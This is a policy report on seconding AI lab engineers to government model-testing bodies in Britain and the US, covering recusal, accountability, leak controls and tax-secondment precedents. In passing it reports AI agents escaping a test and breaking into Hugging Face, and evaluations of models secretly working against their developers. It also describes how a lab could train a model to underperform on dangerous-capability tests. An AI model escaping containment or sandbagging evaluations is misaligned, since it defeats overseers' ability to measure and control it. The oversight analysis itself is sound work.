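A host can tolerate a conflict it should have ended, as the British government briefly did with Clifford, or exclude capable people because of where they used to work, as the Commerce Department may have done with Burns. Preventing one error tends to cause the other. Barring everyone who had worked at a lab would have kept out Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, who helped build AISI. But if hosts let everyone manage their own conflicts, a lab's employee would eventually be in charge of judging that lab's model.

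For a testing body, accepting an evaluator with a hidden stake is probably worse in any single case than rejecting a useful expert, because it could cast doubt on every report that evaluator worked on. But wrongly rejecting an expert is harder to notice, because nobody writes about the weakness that expert would have found. Conflicts of interest do get into the newspapers, so officials who want to avoid embarrassment will tend to exclude too many people, and they may not see the harm until a dangerous model passes its tests.

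Recusals are best decided by whether the person still has a tie to the lab. A current employee, including one on leave, should always stay out of that lab's tests, even if they are honest and the team is short of staff. A former employee who has sold their shares and has no promise of a job should stay out for a fixed period and then be free to work on anything. The American period of one year is reasonable, but a year is a long time in AI, and a host could allow routine work sooner if someone without a tie to the lab supervises it. Political disagreement with a former employer should not affect the decision.

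Before signing an agreement, the host should compare the candidate's recusals with the tests it expects to run over the next six months. If the remaining work would not fill the job, the candidate could resign from the lab and join as an ordinary employee, or stay at the lab and answer the testers' questions.

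## Setting the chain of direction and accountability

Recusal determines which tests a secondee stays out of, but the host and the home employer still have to agree on who is in charge of the secondee's remaining work. They need to allocate at least six responsibilities: assigning daily work, appraising it, disciplining the secondee, recalling them, approving their findings and answering for those findings to the legislature. One organisation has all six in an ordinary job, but a secondment divides them between two. If the agreement leaves one out, the home employer will probably end up with it, because it has the employment contract.

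### Six powers and who should hold them

The table shows how a sound agreement would divide the powers for a secondee. The other columns show how those powers are usually divided for an embedded engineer, who works inside an agency for a supplier, and an embedded evaluator, who works inside a lab for an outside assessor.

| Power | Secondee | Embedded engineer | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
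| Assigning daily work | Host's line manager | Supplier's manager, within the contract | Assessor, within a scope agreed with the lab |
| Appraising | Host | Supplier | Assessor |
| Disciplining | Host can end the placement; only the legal employer can dismiss | Supplier; the agency can withdraw access | Assessor; the lab can withdraw access |
| Recalling | Home employer, after notice and not during a test | Supplier, subject to the contract | Assessor |
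| Approving findings | Host's permanent staff | Agency | Assessor, subject to the lab's redactions |
| Answering to the legislature | Host's director and minister, or agency head | Agency head | Nobody, unless a committee calls the assessor or the lab |

Discipline is the hardest of these to divide. Suppose a secondee from OpenAI shows a friend the results of a test on a Google model. AISI could end the placement that day, but only OpenAI could dismiss the person. AISI also could not explain the case fully without telling OpenAI more about Google's model. The agreement should let the host tell the home employer only which rule the secondee broke. The problem is smaller in the US Tech Force, where the agency is the legal employer throughout the placement.

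Appraisal matters because the secondee's next promotion will probably be at the lab. If nobody there can see the work, the lab's managers may treat the year as a gap, or reward the secondee for whatever the lab gained from it. The host could write a short appraisal of the quality of the work without describing any findings, and the lab could agree to give it the same weight as its own appraisals.

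### From AISI to Parliament

A secondee at AISI would report to a permanent member of staff and, through them, to the directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The directors answer to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who attends cabinet and answers to the prime minister.

Parliament's place in the chain is less clear, because more than one select committee (a group of MPs that scrutinises departments) has a claim to question AISI. Narayan holds his post in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and AISI is still moving between departments. In July 2026, the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. According to the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, AISI did not confirm the request until September, and then offered a date during the party conference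 recess, when members would be away. Byrne gave de Zoete eight days to reply and copied the letter to Narayan. In another letter, Byrne complained that the department had not told his committee directly that Matt Clifford was leaving ARIA.

AISI may simply have been slow because it was busy, and de Zoete did write to Byrne that month about which models it had tested. But the committee's only quick remedy was to complain to the minister. The government set up AISI without an Act of Parliament, so no statute requires it to report. Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state, promised in his *Letter AI Security Institute* of February 2025 to keep updating both Houses on its work, but a later minister could legally drop that promise.

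By convention, officials who appear before a committee speak on behalf of their minister. A secondee should not appear at all, because it would be confusing for, say, an OpenAI employee to tell MPs what the British government thinks of an Anthropic model.

Nobody in this chain can order a lab to hand over a model. When asked in July 2025 whether the government would give AISI statutory powers, the minister, Clark, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Narayan took the same position in April 2026, when an MP asked about compulsory safety assessments, and described AISI's job as building evidence to inform the government's decisions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the chair of the House of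 Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether the labs' voluntary commitments were still enough.

### How AISI lost and regained access

Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to a group of approved American organisations on 1 September 2026, but AISI did not receive it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told Byrne that no organisation outside the US had the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

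Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked AISI to wait for a US review of new models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the government's cyber policy. An unnamed senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's test of Astra could be consistent with that policy if the American review came first, but the public record does not show whether it did. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The British government played down the request's effect.

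AISI had access again in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* relays a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the change, and says he credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He did not name every model AISI now had access to, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was one of them. Asked how long the access would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

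AISI therefore regained access through diplomacy and could lose it the same way. A British law compelling labs to submit models would help only partly, because the US can forbid a company to share them. The June export controls came close to that when the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national". According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under such an order, a British engineer seconded from Anthropic to AISI would have lost access too.

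The dispute would also have put an American secondee in a difficult position. An Anthropic engineer at AISI in September might have known Mythos 5.1 well while AISI was not allowed to see it, and AISI's managers would have been tempted to ask the engineer about it. The agreement should forbid such questions and send every request for access through the directors. Otherwise the secondee has to choose between the host and the home employer in a dispute with the White House on one side.

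### Executive Order 14409

In the US the main document is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had dropped an earlier draft just before a planned signing in May. That draft asked labs to give the government 90 days with a new model, and the final order asks for up to 30. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the shorter period would let labs comply without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

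The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asks for two things within 60 days. One is a classified benchmarking process that measures how capable AI models are at cyber operations and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help the government choose those partners. The order divides the work as follows:

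- **The National Security Agency (NSA)** acts for the Department of War. Its director decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
- **The Treasury** shares the lead on both tasks. It also has to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.
- **Homeland Security** shares the lead too, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks.
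- **Commerce** has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

CAISI therefore has no formal say in the most important decision under the order, though its staff may well do some of the technical work. In October 2026, CAISI, CISA and the NSA's AI security centre wrote ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break out of their limits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves unclear who should build the benchmark, and that it relies on existing budgets.

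An expert seconded to CAISI could therefore produce a finding that the NSA's director uses, or ignores, in a decision the expert never sees. A secondee who wanted to influence designations would have to work at the NSA, which requires a security clearance. The order's only staffing provision directs OPM to expand the Tech Force's routes for recruiting cybersecurity specialists, who would not necessarily evaluate models.

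Critics dispute that this scheme is voluntary. Breaking Defense quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as saying that a company can refuse to hand over a model but can't refuse the label, which the NSA applies using a benchmark that the company can't see or contest. The order requires officials to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

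The administration's conduct that summer gave companies other reasons to cooperate. Ten days after signing the order, it imposed the export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and opened it to everyone only after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing, although the order expressly says that it does not authorise licensing. The centre, a left-leaning think tank that often opposes Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that one president can restrict a model without published rules or a court's review.

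### What Congress and the public are told

The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but it doesn't require this of the voluntary framework. Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August and the White House decided not to publish it, so outsiders do not know what the government asks of the labs. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted Astra. The NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's part in the programme in August but did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

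Some of this secrecy is defensible. Publishing the list of cyber tasks that trigger a review would show attackers what the government fears and let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the framework is mostly a way to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

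However, the government can keep a test secret without keeping the rules secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the example of export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths at which the controls applied, so companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing the capabilities that trigger a review, the deadlines and the possible outcomes. In September, groups from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). By mid-October it had not done so. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unknown whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI's access to models depends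 partly on a document that the British public can't read.

Some conclusions do reach the public. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announced that American labs had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They said there was no immediate and widespread threat but did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Readers can tell that the agencies had looked at the problem, but can't check their assurance about the threat.

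Congress is not much better off on paper, because the order does not require anyone to report to it. Members can ask questions, and the intelligence committees can receive classified briefings from the NSA. On 3 August, senators including Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner demanded answers after the Anthropic shutdown and the OpenAI incident, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that in October Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to set federal standards and require independent testing.

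The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November, would replace part of the voluntary system by requiring developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under such a law, a release could legally depend on a secondee's finding, which would strengthen the case for keeping lab employees out of the final judgement.

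Pressure from Congress is likely to grow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. An agency that borrows staff from a lab should expect a subpoena for the secondment agreement and should write terms it can defend at a public hearing.

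### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. It is a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its three vice-chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor of OPM, which runs the Tech Force. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

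The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. There was no public sign of the report by early December 2026.

Its charter also includes a review of how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents. Officials said it would leave managing risks mainly to the industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The published descriptions don't mention it testing models, so a technical secondee would have little to do there. It still matters for secondments because the president can extend its life or transfer its functions to an agency. A secondment to CAISI that starts in January could have a different chain of command by spring, and the agreement should specify who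 takes over the host's powers if that happens.

### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

The NSA also had about six Anthropic engineers on site to help it use Mythos in cyber operations, according to a 2026 Financial Times report based on anonymous sources. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* summarises the report. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations or only set up and maintain the model.

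Who is responsible depends on that difference. An engineer who installs software and trains analysts can remain under Anthropic's direction without much trouble. If the same engineer adjusts the model in the middle of an operation against a foreign network, someone in government must have authority over that act, because such decisions belong to the state. Anthropic's managers probably could not supervise it anyway, since most would lack the clearance to know what the engineer was doing. An agency that wants this kind of help should either appoint the engineer temporarily, under its own direction, or have its own operators type the commands.

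The placement happened during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. The supply chain risk label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company's lawsuit over the label was still unresolved in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. So one part of the department relied on Anthropic's engineers while another told suppliers to avoid the company. Either side could have ended the arrangement for reasons unrelated to the engineers' work.

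The agency also has a conflict of interest. Under the executive order, the NSA's director decides whether Anthropic's models are covered, but the NSA depends on one of those models, Mythos, and has Anthropic engineers on site to run it. There is no public evidence that the engineers have seen the classified benchmark. The NSA should make sure that they can't, and that officials who benefit from Mythos don't grade it. Congress's intelligence committees can check this, but they do much of their work in private.

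### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the US Army took the opposite approach and commissioned four technology executives directly into the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They joined a new unit called Detachment 201, which advises the Army on technology. They serve part-time and could keep their civilian jobs.

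On paper, a reserve commission has the clearest chain of any arrangement here. A reserve officer on duty has a commander, who can give orders and write the appraisal, and military law covers any misconduct. The commander reports up to the Army's civilian leaders, who answer to the armed services committees of Congress. The company can't recall the officer from duty as it could a contractor.

But the Army has those powers for only a few weeks a year. For the rest of the year, the officers are senior figures at companies that sell to the armed forces or may want to. A commander can order Colonel Bosworth to stay out of a headset contract but has no say in what he does at Meta. Rank also helps the executives, since a junior procurement officer may hesitate to contradict a lieutenant colonel who runs technology at one of the world's largest companies. A strict chain of command does little about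 divided loyalty, so a testing body should still require recusal from secondees who hold military rank or have sworn an oath.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab is an independent non-profit, formally separate from both the state and the companies, but supported by government money and commitments from companies. An expert on loan to it would take direction from the lab's own managers, and a minister who disliked a finding could not simply instruct those managers to change it, which is stronger protection than AISI has.

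The lab's independence makes it harder to say who answers to Parliament for its work. A committee can ask the minister who provided the money what it bought, and can invite the lab's director to give evidence, but no minister is responsible for the lab's scientific judgements. A company that can withdraw its support after a bad result also has some power over the findings, even without a right to approve them. The lab should therefore secure each company's commitment for a fixed period and publish the terms. Anyone seconded to the lab from a contributing company should not work on that company's models.

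Such a placement is not strictly a secondment into government. It may still suit some lab biologists better, because they could develop tests for AISI to adopt, and AISI's permanent staff would judge whether the tests were good.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Soon after Dario Amodei proposed giving embedded evaluators employee-level access at Anthropic, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

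Anthropic made an awkward first choice in Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. (Faculty is the company that lent an employee to DSIT in 2024.) Anthropic is paying for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab they do other significant business with.

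Two anonymous sources told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, carried by The Indian Express). The labs feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea was to have lab employees watch them work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports and redacted only confidential information.

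The agreements that followed improve on those early positions. In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

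OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November to act as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but points out that they get the access OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs, which is less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

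The value of formal access also depends on whether staff feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this, according to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an evaluator who relies on conversations will learn less if employees think they could lose their jobs for talking.

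Anthropic has compared METR to the inspectors regulators station in large banks. But those inspectors work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish or leave. Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors of the House bill, also argued that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Still, these testers can see training data and internal records that AISI and CAISI may never see, so a government could learn a good deal by reading their reports and asking them questions, without borrowing anyone from a lab.

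### A finding that could delay a release

Suppose AISI is testing an unreleased model from Lab B, which plans to launch it on Friday. One tester is seconded from Lab A, a competitor. Lab B has agreed that the secondee may look for faults, while permanent staff judge and report them. On Monday afternoon, the secondee finds a way to get detailed help from the model with an attack on a water treatment plant. The deadlines in this hypothetical case are suggestions.

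The secondee tells the permanent evaluator in charge of the test the same afternoon and saves the exact prompts and answers in AISI's records. They tell nobody at Lab A, including their manager there, and don't ring a friend at Lab B. On Tuesday morning a permanent colleague repeats the attack without the secondee's help. This protects both the secondee and Lab B, since Lab A would benefit from a delay at Lab B and someone is bound to point that out later.

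If the attack works again, AISI tells Lab B at once through its usual contact there, without waiting for a polished report, so that Lab B has time to fix the fault. The directors hear the same day and decide whether the fault is serious enough to report to the minister. They should use a threshold that AISI set before the test began, because by Tuesday evening everyone will know the consequences of a delay, and that could sway the decision.

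The evaluator in charge can overrule the secondee on the finding, for example by judging that the instructions would not work in a real plant. A director can overrule the evaluator on how serious the finding is, but should write down the reason. The minister can decide what the government does with the finding, including whether to press Lab B for a delay or warn water companies, but should not change the finding itself. Lab B can correct errors and ask AISI to keep technical details private. Lab A has no say, and the secondment's notice terms prevent it from recalling its engineer until the test is over.

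If Lab B thinks the risk is acceptable, it can release the model on Friday, and none of these people can stop it. AISI can then publish its assessment or warn other parts of the government.

An attack that works on one lab's model often works on others, so the secondee may suspect that Lab A's current model has the same weakness. The recusal bars them from testing it, and they will be strongly tempted to warn their colleagues at Lab A. The host should plan for a permanent evaluator to run the test instead. If the attack works, AISI should tell both labs at the same time, so that neither gets a head start.

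At CAISI the early steps would be the same, but the later ones are harder to predict. The finding would go to NIST's director, who is the centre's acting head, and then to the commerce secretary. Because it concerns a cyber attack, it could also affect whether the NSA's director designates the model as covered. The Commerce Department might restrict the model, as it did with Anthropic's. If staff are still reporting informally to a White House office, an official there could hear about the finding before NIST's director and ask for softer wording, perhaps without leaving a record. The secondment agreement should name one person who can give instructions about findings, and staff should log any such instruction from anyone else.

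**Where the secondee can complain.** Suppose a director decides that the finding is minor, and the secondee thinks this is wrong and possibly a favour to Lab B. The secondee should be able to put a written dissent in the test record, which stays there whatever AISI publishes. They then need someone outside the team to hear the complaint. British civil servants can take concerns about improper conduct to a nominated officer in their department and then to the Civil Service Commission. A secondee still employed by a lab may not have a right to use the Commission, so the agreement should let them use the department's internal route and name an independent person to hear an appeal.

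In the US, a Tech Force fellow can normally go to the department's inspector general, or to the Office of Special Counsel if a manager retaliates. A guest researcher can also write to the inspector general but may have weaker protection. If the finding is classified, either must use a channel cleared for it, which excludes journalists and most congressional staff.

The lab should promise in the same agreement not to punish the secondee for a complaint made through these routes. An engineer from Lab A who complains that AISI was too lenient with Lab A may displease the employer they are due to return to within the year.

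## Controlling information during the secondment and after the return

A secondee can obey every recusal and still pass on what they overhear. Information can go from the host to the home lab, or from the lab into a government office where a competitor's engineer may also work. Most of the controls also make the secondee less useful, so the host has to decide which secrets are important enough to justify them.

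### What can leak

Other labs will worry most about secondees learning of **their unreleased models and methods**. A secondee from Lab A who joins a test of Lab B's model might learn its release date, its weak points and perhaps how Lab B trained it. Lab A could then bring forward a launch or save months of research.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) report, sorts the risks of letting outsiders examine a closed model into seven categories: theft of the model, "capability reconstruction" (learning enough about how a company built a model to build a similar one), tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work has ended. Capability reconstruction is probably the main danger from a secondee, because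 a secondee could do it without stealing any files. The report lists competitors and insiders among the people most likely to attempt it, and a rival's engineer on a testing team belongs to both groups.

The report also uses three levels of access. At AL1, or black-box access, a tester can send the model prompts and read its answers, but sees little else. AL2 adds a partial view of the model's workings and the ability to retrain it on new data. At AL3 the tester can see everything, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training data and internal documents.

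A host could reasonably limit secondees to AL1 when they test a rival's models and keep the higher levels for permanent staff. Secondees are most useful for finding holes in a rival's safeguards, which often requires little more than AL1. Their search would be shallower, though, because testers who see only a model's answers can misjudge why it behaves as it does. AL1 also carries a risk of theft through ordinary querying, which Hurel and colleagues rate as medium because someone can train a copy on a large number of the model's answers.

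These ratings are indicative and based on published research, known incidents and expert opinion. Google supported the project, which does not cover government testers. The project deals with protecting the labs' secrets, but a secondment also puts the government's secrets at risk.

**Test questions and thresholds** are the most valuable of those. A lab that knew the questions could train its model to the test. Labs want low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, unlike on most AI benchmarks, so the lab could teach the model to fail particular questions about growing a pathogen while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. If it also knew the threshold, it could stop as soon as the model scored just below it. That worry also helps explain the secrecy of the NSA's benchmark.

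A lab can also learn test questions without a secondee. When testers use a model on the lab's servers, every prompt passes through the lab's systems, and the lab could keep a copy. The host should either get a written promise that the lab will not store or study the prompts, or run the model on the host's own hardware, which few labs will want to allow. But a secondee may also know questions the host has not used yet and how it marks the answers.

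The easiest protection is to show each secondee a random part of the question set. Suppose a host has 200 questions and a secondee from Lab A works with 50 of them. A year after the secondee goes home, Lab A's new model correctly answers 60 of the other 150 questions (40%) but only 5 of the 50 that the secondee knew (10%). That gap is far too large to be chance. The host would know not to trust the lower figure, though the gap would not prove who leaked the questions. The drawback is that the secondee can't help to improve the other 150.

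**Classified intelligence** might include what a hostile state's hackers can do, or evidence that they are trying to steal a lab's weights. Governments usually protect it by requiring a security clearance and giving each person access only to what they need for their task. If a clearance took six months and the host gave the secondee no work until it came through, half of a one-year secondment would be lost.

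A clearance also does not guarantee that a secondee will keep secrets from their lab. Vetting officers look for debts, foreign ties and dishonesty that might lead someone to betray the state. A loyal secondee with none of these may still feel obliged to warn friends at a lab that spies are targeting them. The host should arrange for an authorised official to give that warning, so that the secondee does not have to choose between obeying the law and protecting their colleagues.

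**The home lab's own secrets** can leak the other way, from the lab to the government. Testers will want to know how the lab gets its models to perform well, and an engineer trying to help may reveal a trade secret without noticing. Once an official writes it down, the lab no longer controls it, and journalists and competitors can request the record under British or American freedom of information laws. Both countries protect trade secrets, but an official has to recognise one in the file to withhold it. Secondees from different labs could also pass secrets to each other, which may break competition law.

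The host can let a lab list the subjects its engineer must not discuss. But a long list would defeat the purpose of the secondment, because the best reason to borrow the engineer was their current knowledge of the lab's methods.

### The controls and their costs

| Control | Useful against | Weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Betrayal of state secrets | Says little about loyalty to a lab | Months of waiting |
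| Separate workspaces | Overheard conversations and glimpsed screens | People still have lunch together | Colleagues learn less from the secondee |
| Need-to-know limits | Large leaks by one person | Someone has to judge the need correctly | Slower work, and faults that nobody connects |
| Access logs | Unusual copying or browsing | No record of what people heard or remembered | Staff time to read the logs |
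| Confidentiality agreement | Careless disclosure | Depends on detecting the leak | Little money, but may discourage complaints |
| Criminal law | Deliberate disclosure | Hard to prove, with gaps in coverage | May put off cautious candidates |

The host needs technical safeguards as well as trustworthy people. Hurel and colleagues recall that in February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate protection, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The host should therefore let secondees work on a rival's model only inside a system that blocks copying. This will annoy engineers who are used to their own tools, but it harms the evaluation less than keeping them away from the model altogether.

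The main American criminal law on this subject, section 1905 of title 18, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets or other confidential business information without legal authority. The maximum prison sentence is one year, and a convicted employee also loses their job. The law covers what a Tech Force fellow learns in government about a rival's unreleased model.

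Section 1905 is of limited use to a testing body because it protects information about companies, so it does not obviously cover test questions that the government wrote. It also may not cover a guest researcher at NIST. Its wording is aimed at people who are federal employees when they disclose the secret. Congress expressly included former participants in the old exchange under chapter 37 of title 5, but not former federal employees in general, so a fellow who talks after returning to OpenAI may not be covered. Ordinary trade secret law would still apply, with a maximum of ten years in prison for theft, but prosecutors would have to prove intent.

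Britain has no general equivalent. The Official Secrets Act covers defence, intelligence and a few other subjects, and would not normally protect a company's unreleased model. AISI would have to rely mostly on the secondment agreement and the law of confidence, under which it could sue but not prosecute.

### Who may publish the findings

The host should decide what to publish. A secondee should need the host's written permission before publicly sharing anything from the placement, including in a conference talk or blog post.

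The company whose model the host tested should see a draft of the report. It can reasonably ask the host to correct errors, remove trade secrets and withhold the details of a dangerous flaw until the company has fixed it. It should not be able to remove a conclusion because it dislikes it, or delay the report indefinitely. Ten working days would be a sensible limit for the review, with an extension only if a dangerous flaw is still unfixed. The secondee's home lab should see the report when everyone else does, unless the report is about its own model.

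Confidentiality can also hide a disagreement from the public. Suppose AISI thinks a flaw is serious and the lab thinks it is trivial. If the lab can talk about the test and AISI can't, the public will hear that government experts examined the model but not what worried them. When Anthropic described CAISI's favourable view of its safeguards in 2026, outsiders had only the company's account of that view.

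The testing agreement should therefore let the host publish its own words whenever a lab describes the host's findings in public. If the two sides disagree about how serious a flaw is, the report should give both views. It should also list the kinds of material the host removed at the lab's request, as METR can do with its reports on Anthropic. A disagreement inside the testing team needs more care, because readers might guess that the dissenter was the secondee. The report can record that the team was divided without giving names or employers.

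### Accountants at the UK Treasury

Governments have faced these problems for much longer in tax. In April 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, criticised the four largest accountancy firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, for lending staff to the government. The secondees gave technical advice on new tax laws to the Treasury and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. They then returned to firms that earned £2 billion a year from tax work in the UK, much of it helping clients pay less tax.

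HMRC had a good reason to want them. It had 65 specialists in transfer pricing, the prices that parts of a multinational charge each other, while the firms had 250, according to UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013).

The committee wrote of the "poacher, turned gamekeeper, turned poacher again", and its example was the patent box, which gives companies a lower tax rate on profits from patented inventions. *This is a ridiculous conflict of interest which should be banned* (Roxburgh, 2013) reports that KPMG seconded staff who advised on the rules, and that the firm then produced marketing brochures presenting the rules as a business opportunity to reduce UK tax.

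Jonathan Bridges, the KPMG secondee, rejected the Public Accounts Committee's criticisms and denied that he had looked for loopholes for clients to exploit, according to International Tax Review's *KPMG Treasury secondee behind UK patent box hits back at PAC criticisms*. Tax Journal's *PAC’s analysis ‘bears almost no resemblance to reality’* reported that KPMG said its secondees did not write legislation or make policy, and that the Treasury called it "totally absurd" to suggest that the government should not work with people affected by its policies. Taxation's *The Public Accounts Committee is wrong about the loaning of tax advisers* (2013) argued that secondments benefited both sides, since HMRC needed wide commercial knowledge.

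The case against KPMG was weaker than the committee's language suggested. The government created the patent box to lower companies' tax, so a brochure encouraging its use is not evidence of abuse. In its summary, the committee also does not accuse anyone of passing on a confidential document. But a confidentiality agreement would not have dealt with the committee's main complaint. Someone who had helped officials with the rules would understand why they had chosen each one and where they had been unsure, and KPMG could sell that understanding to clients. The firms conceded that people might think they were influencing the law to help large clients at the expense of smaller businesses.

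Margaret Hodge, who chaired the committee, called the practice a "ridiculous conflict of interest" and said it should be banned. The committee's formal recommendation was milder. It asked the Treasury to make sure a new code of conduct for tax advisers explained how to manage the conflict.

### The PwC leak in Australia

The PwC Australia scandal was a much clearer breach of confidence, but it involved an adviser, not a secondee. Peter Collins, a senior tax partner, stayed at the firm while the Australian Treasury consulted him about laws to stop multinationals avoiding tax. He signed a confidentiality agreement in December 2013, attended confidential briefings, and shared what he learned with colleagues in Australia and abroad. PwC used the information to market ways around a law that took effect in January 2016. This put A$180 million of tax a year at risk and brought the firm at least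 A$2.5 million in new income, according to the Parliament of Australia's *PwC* (2023).

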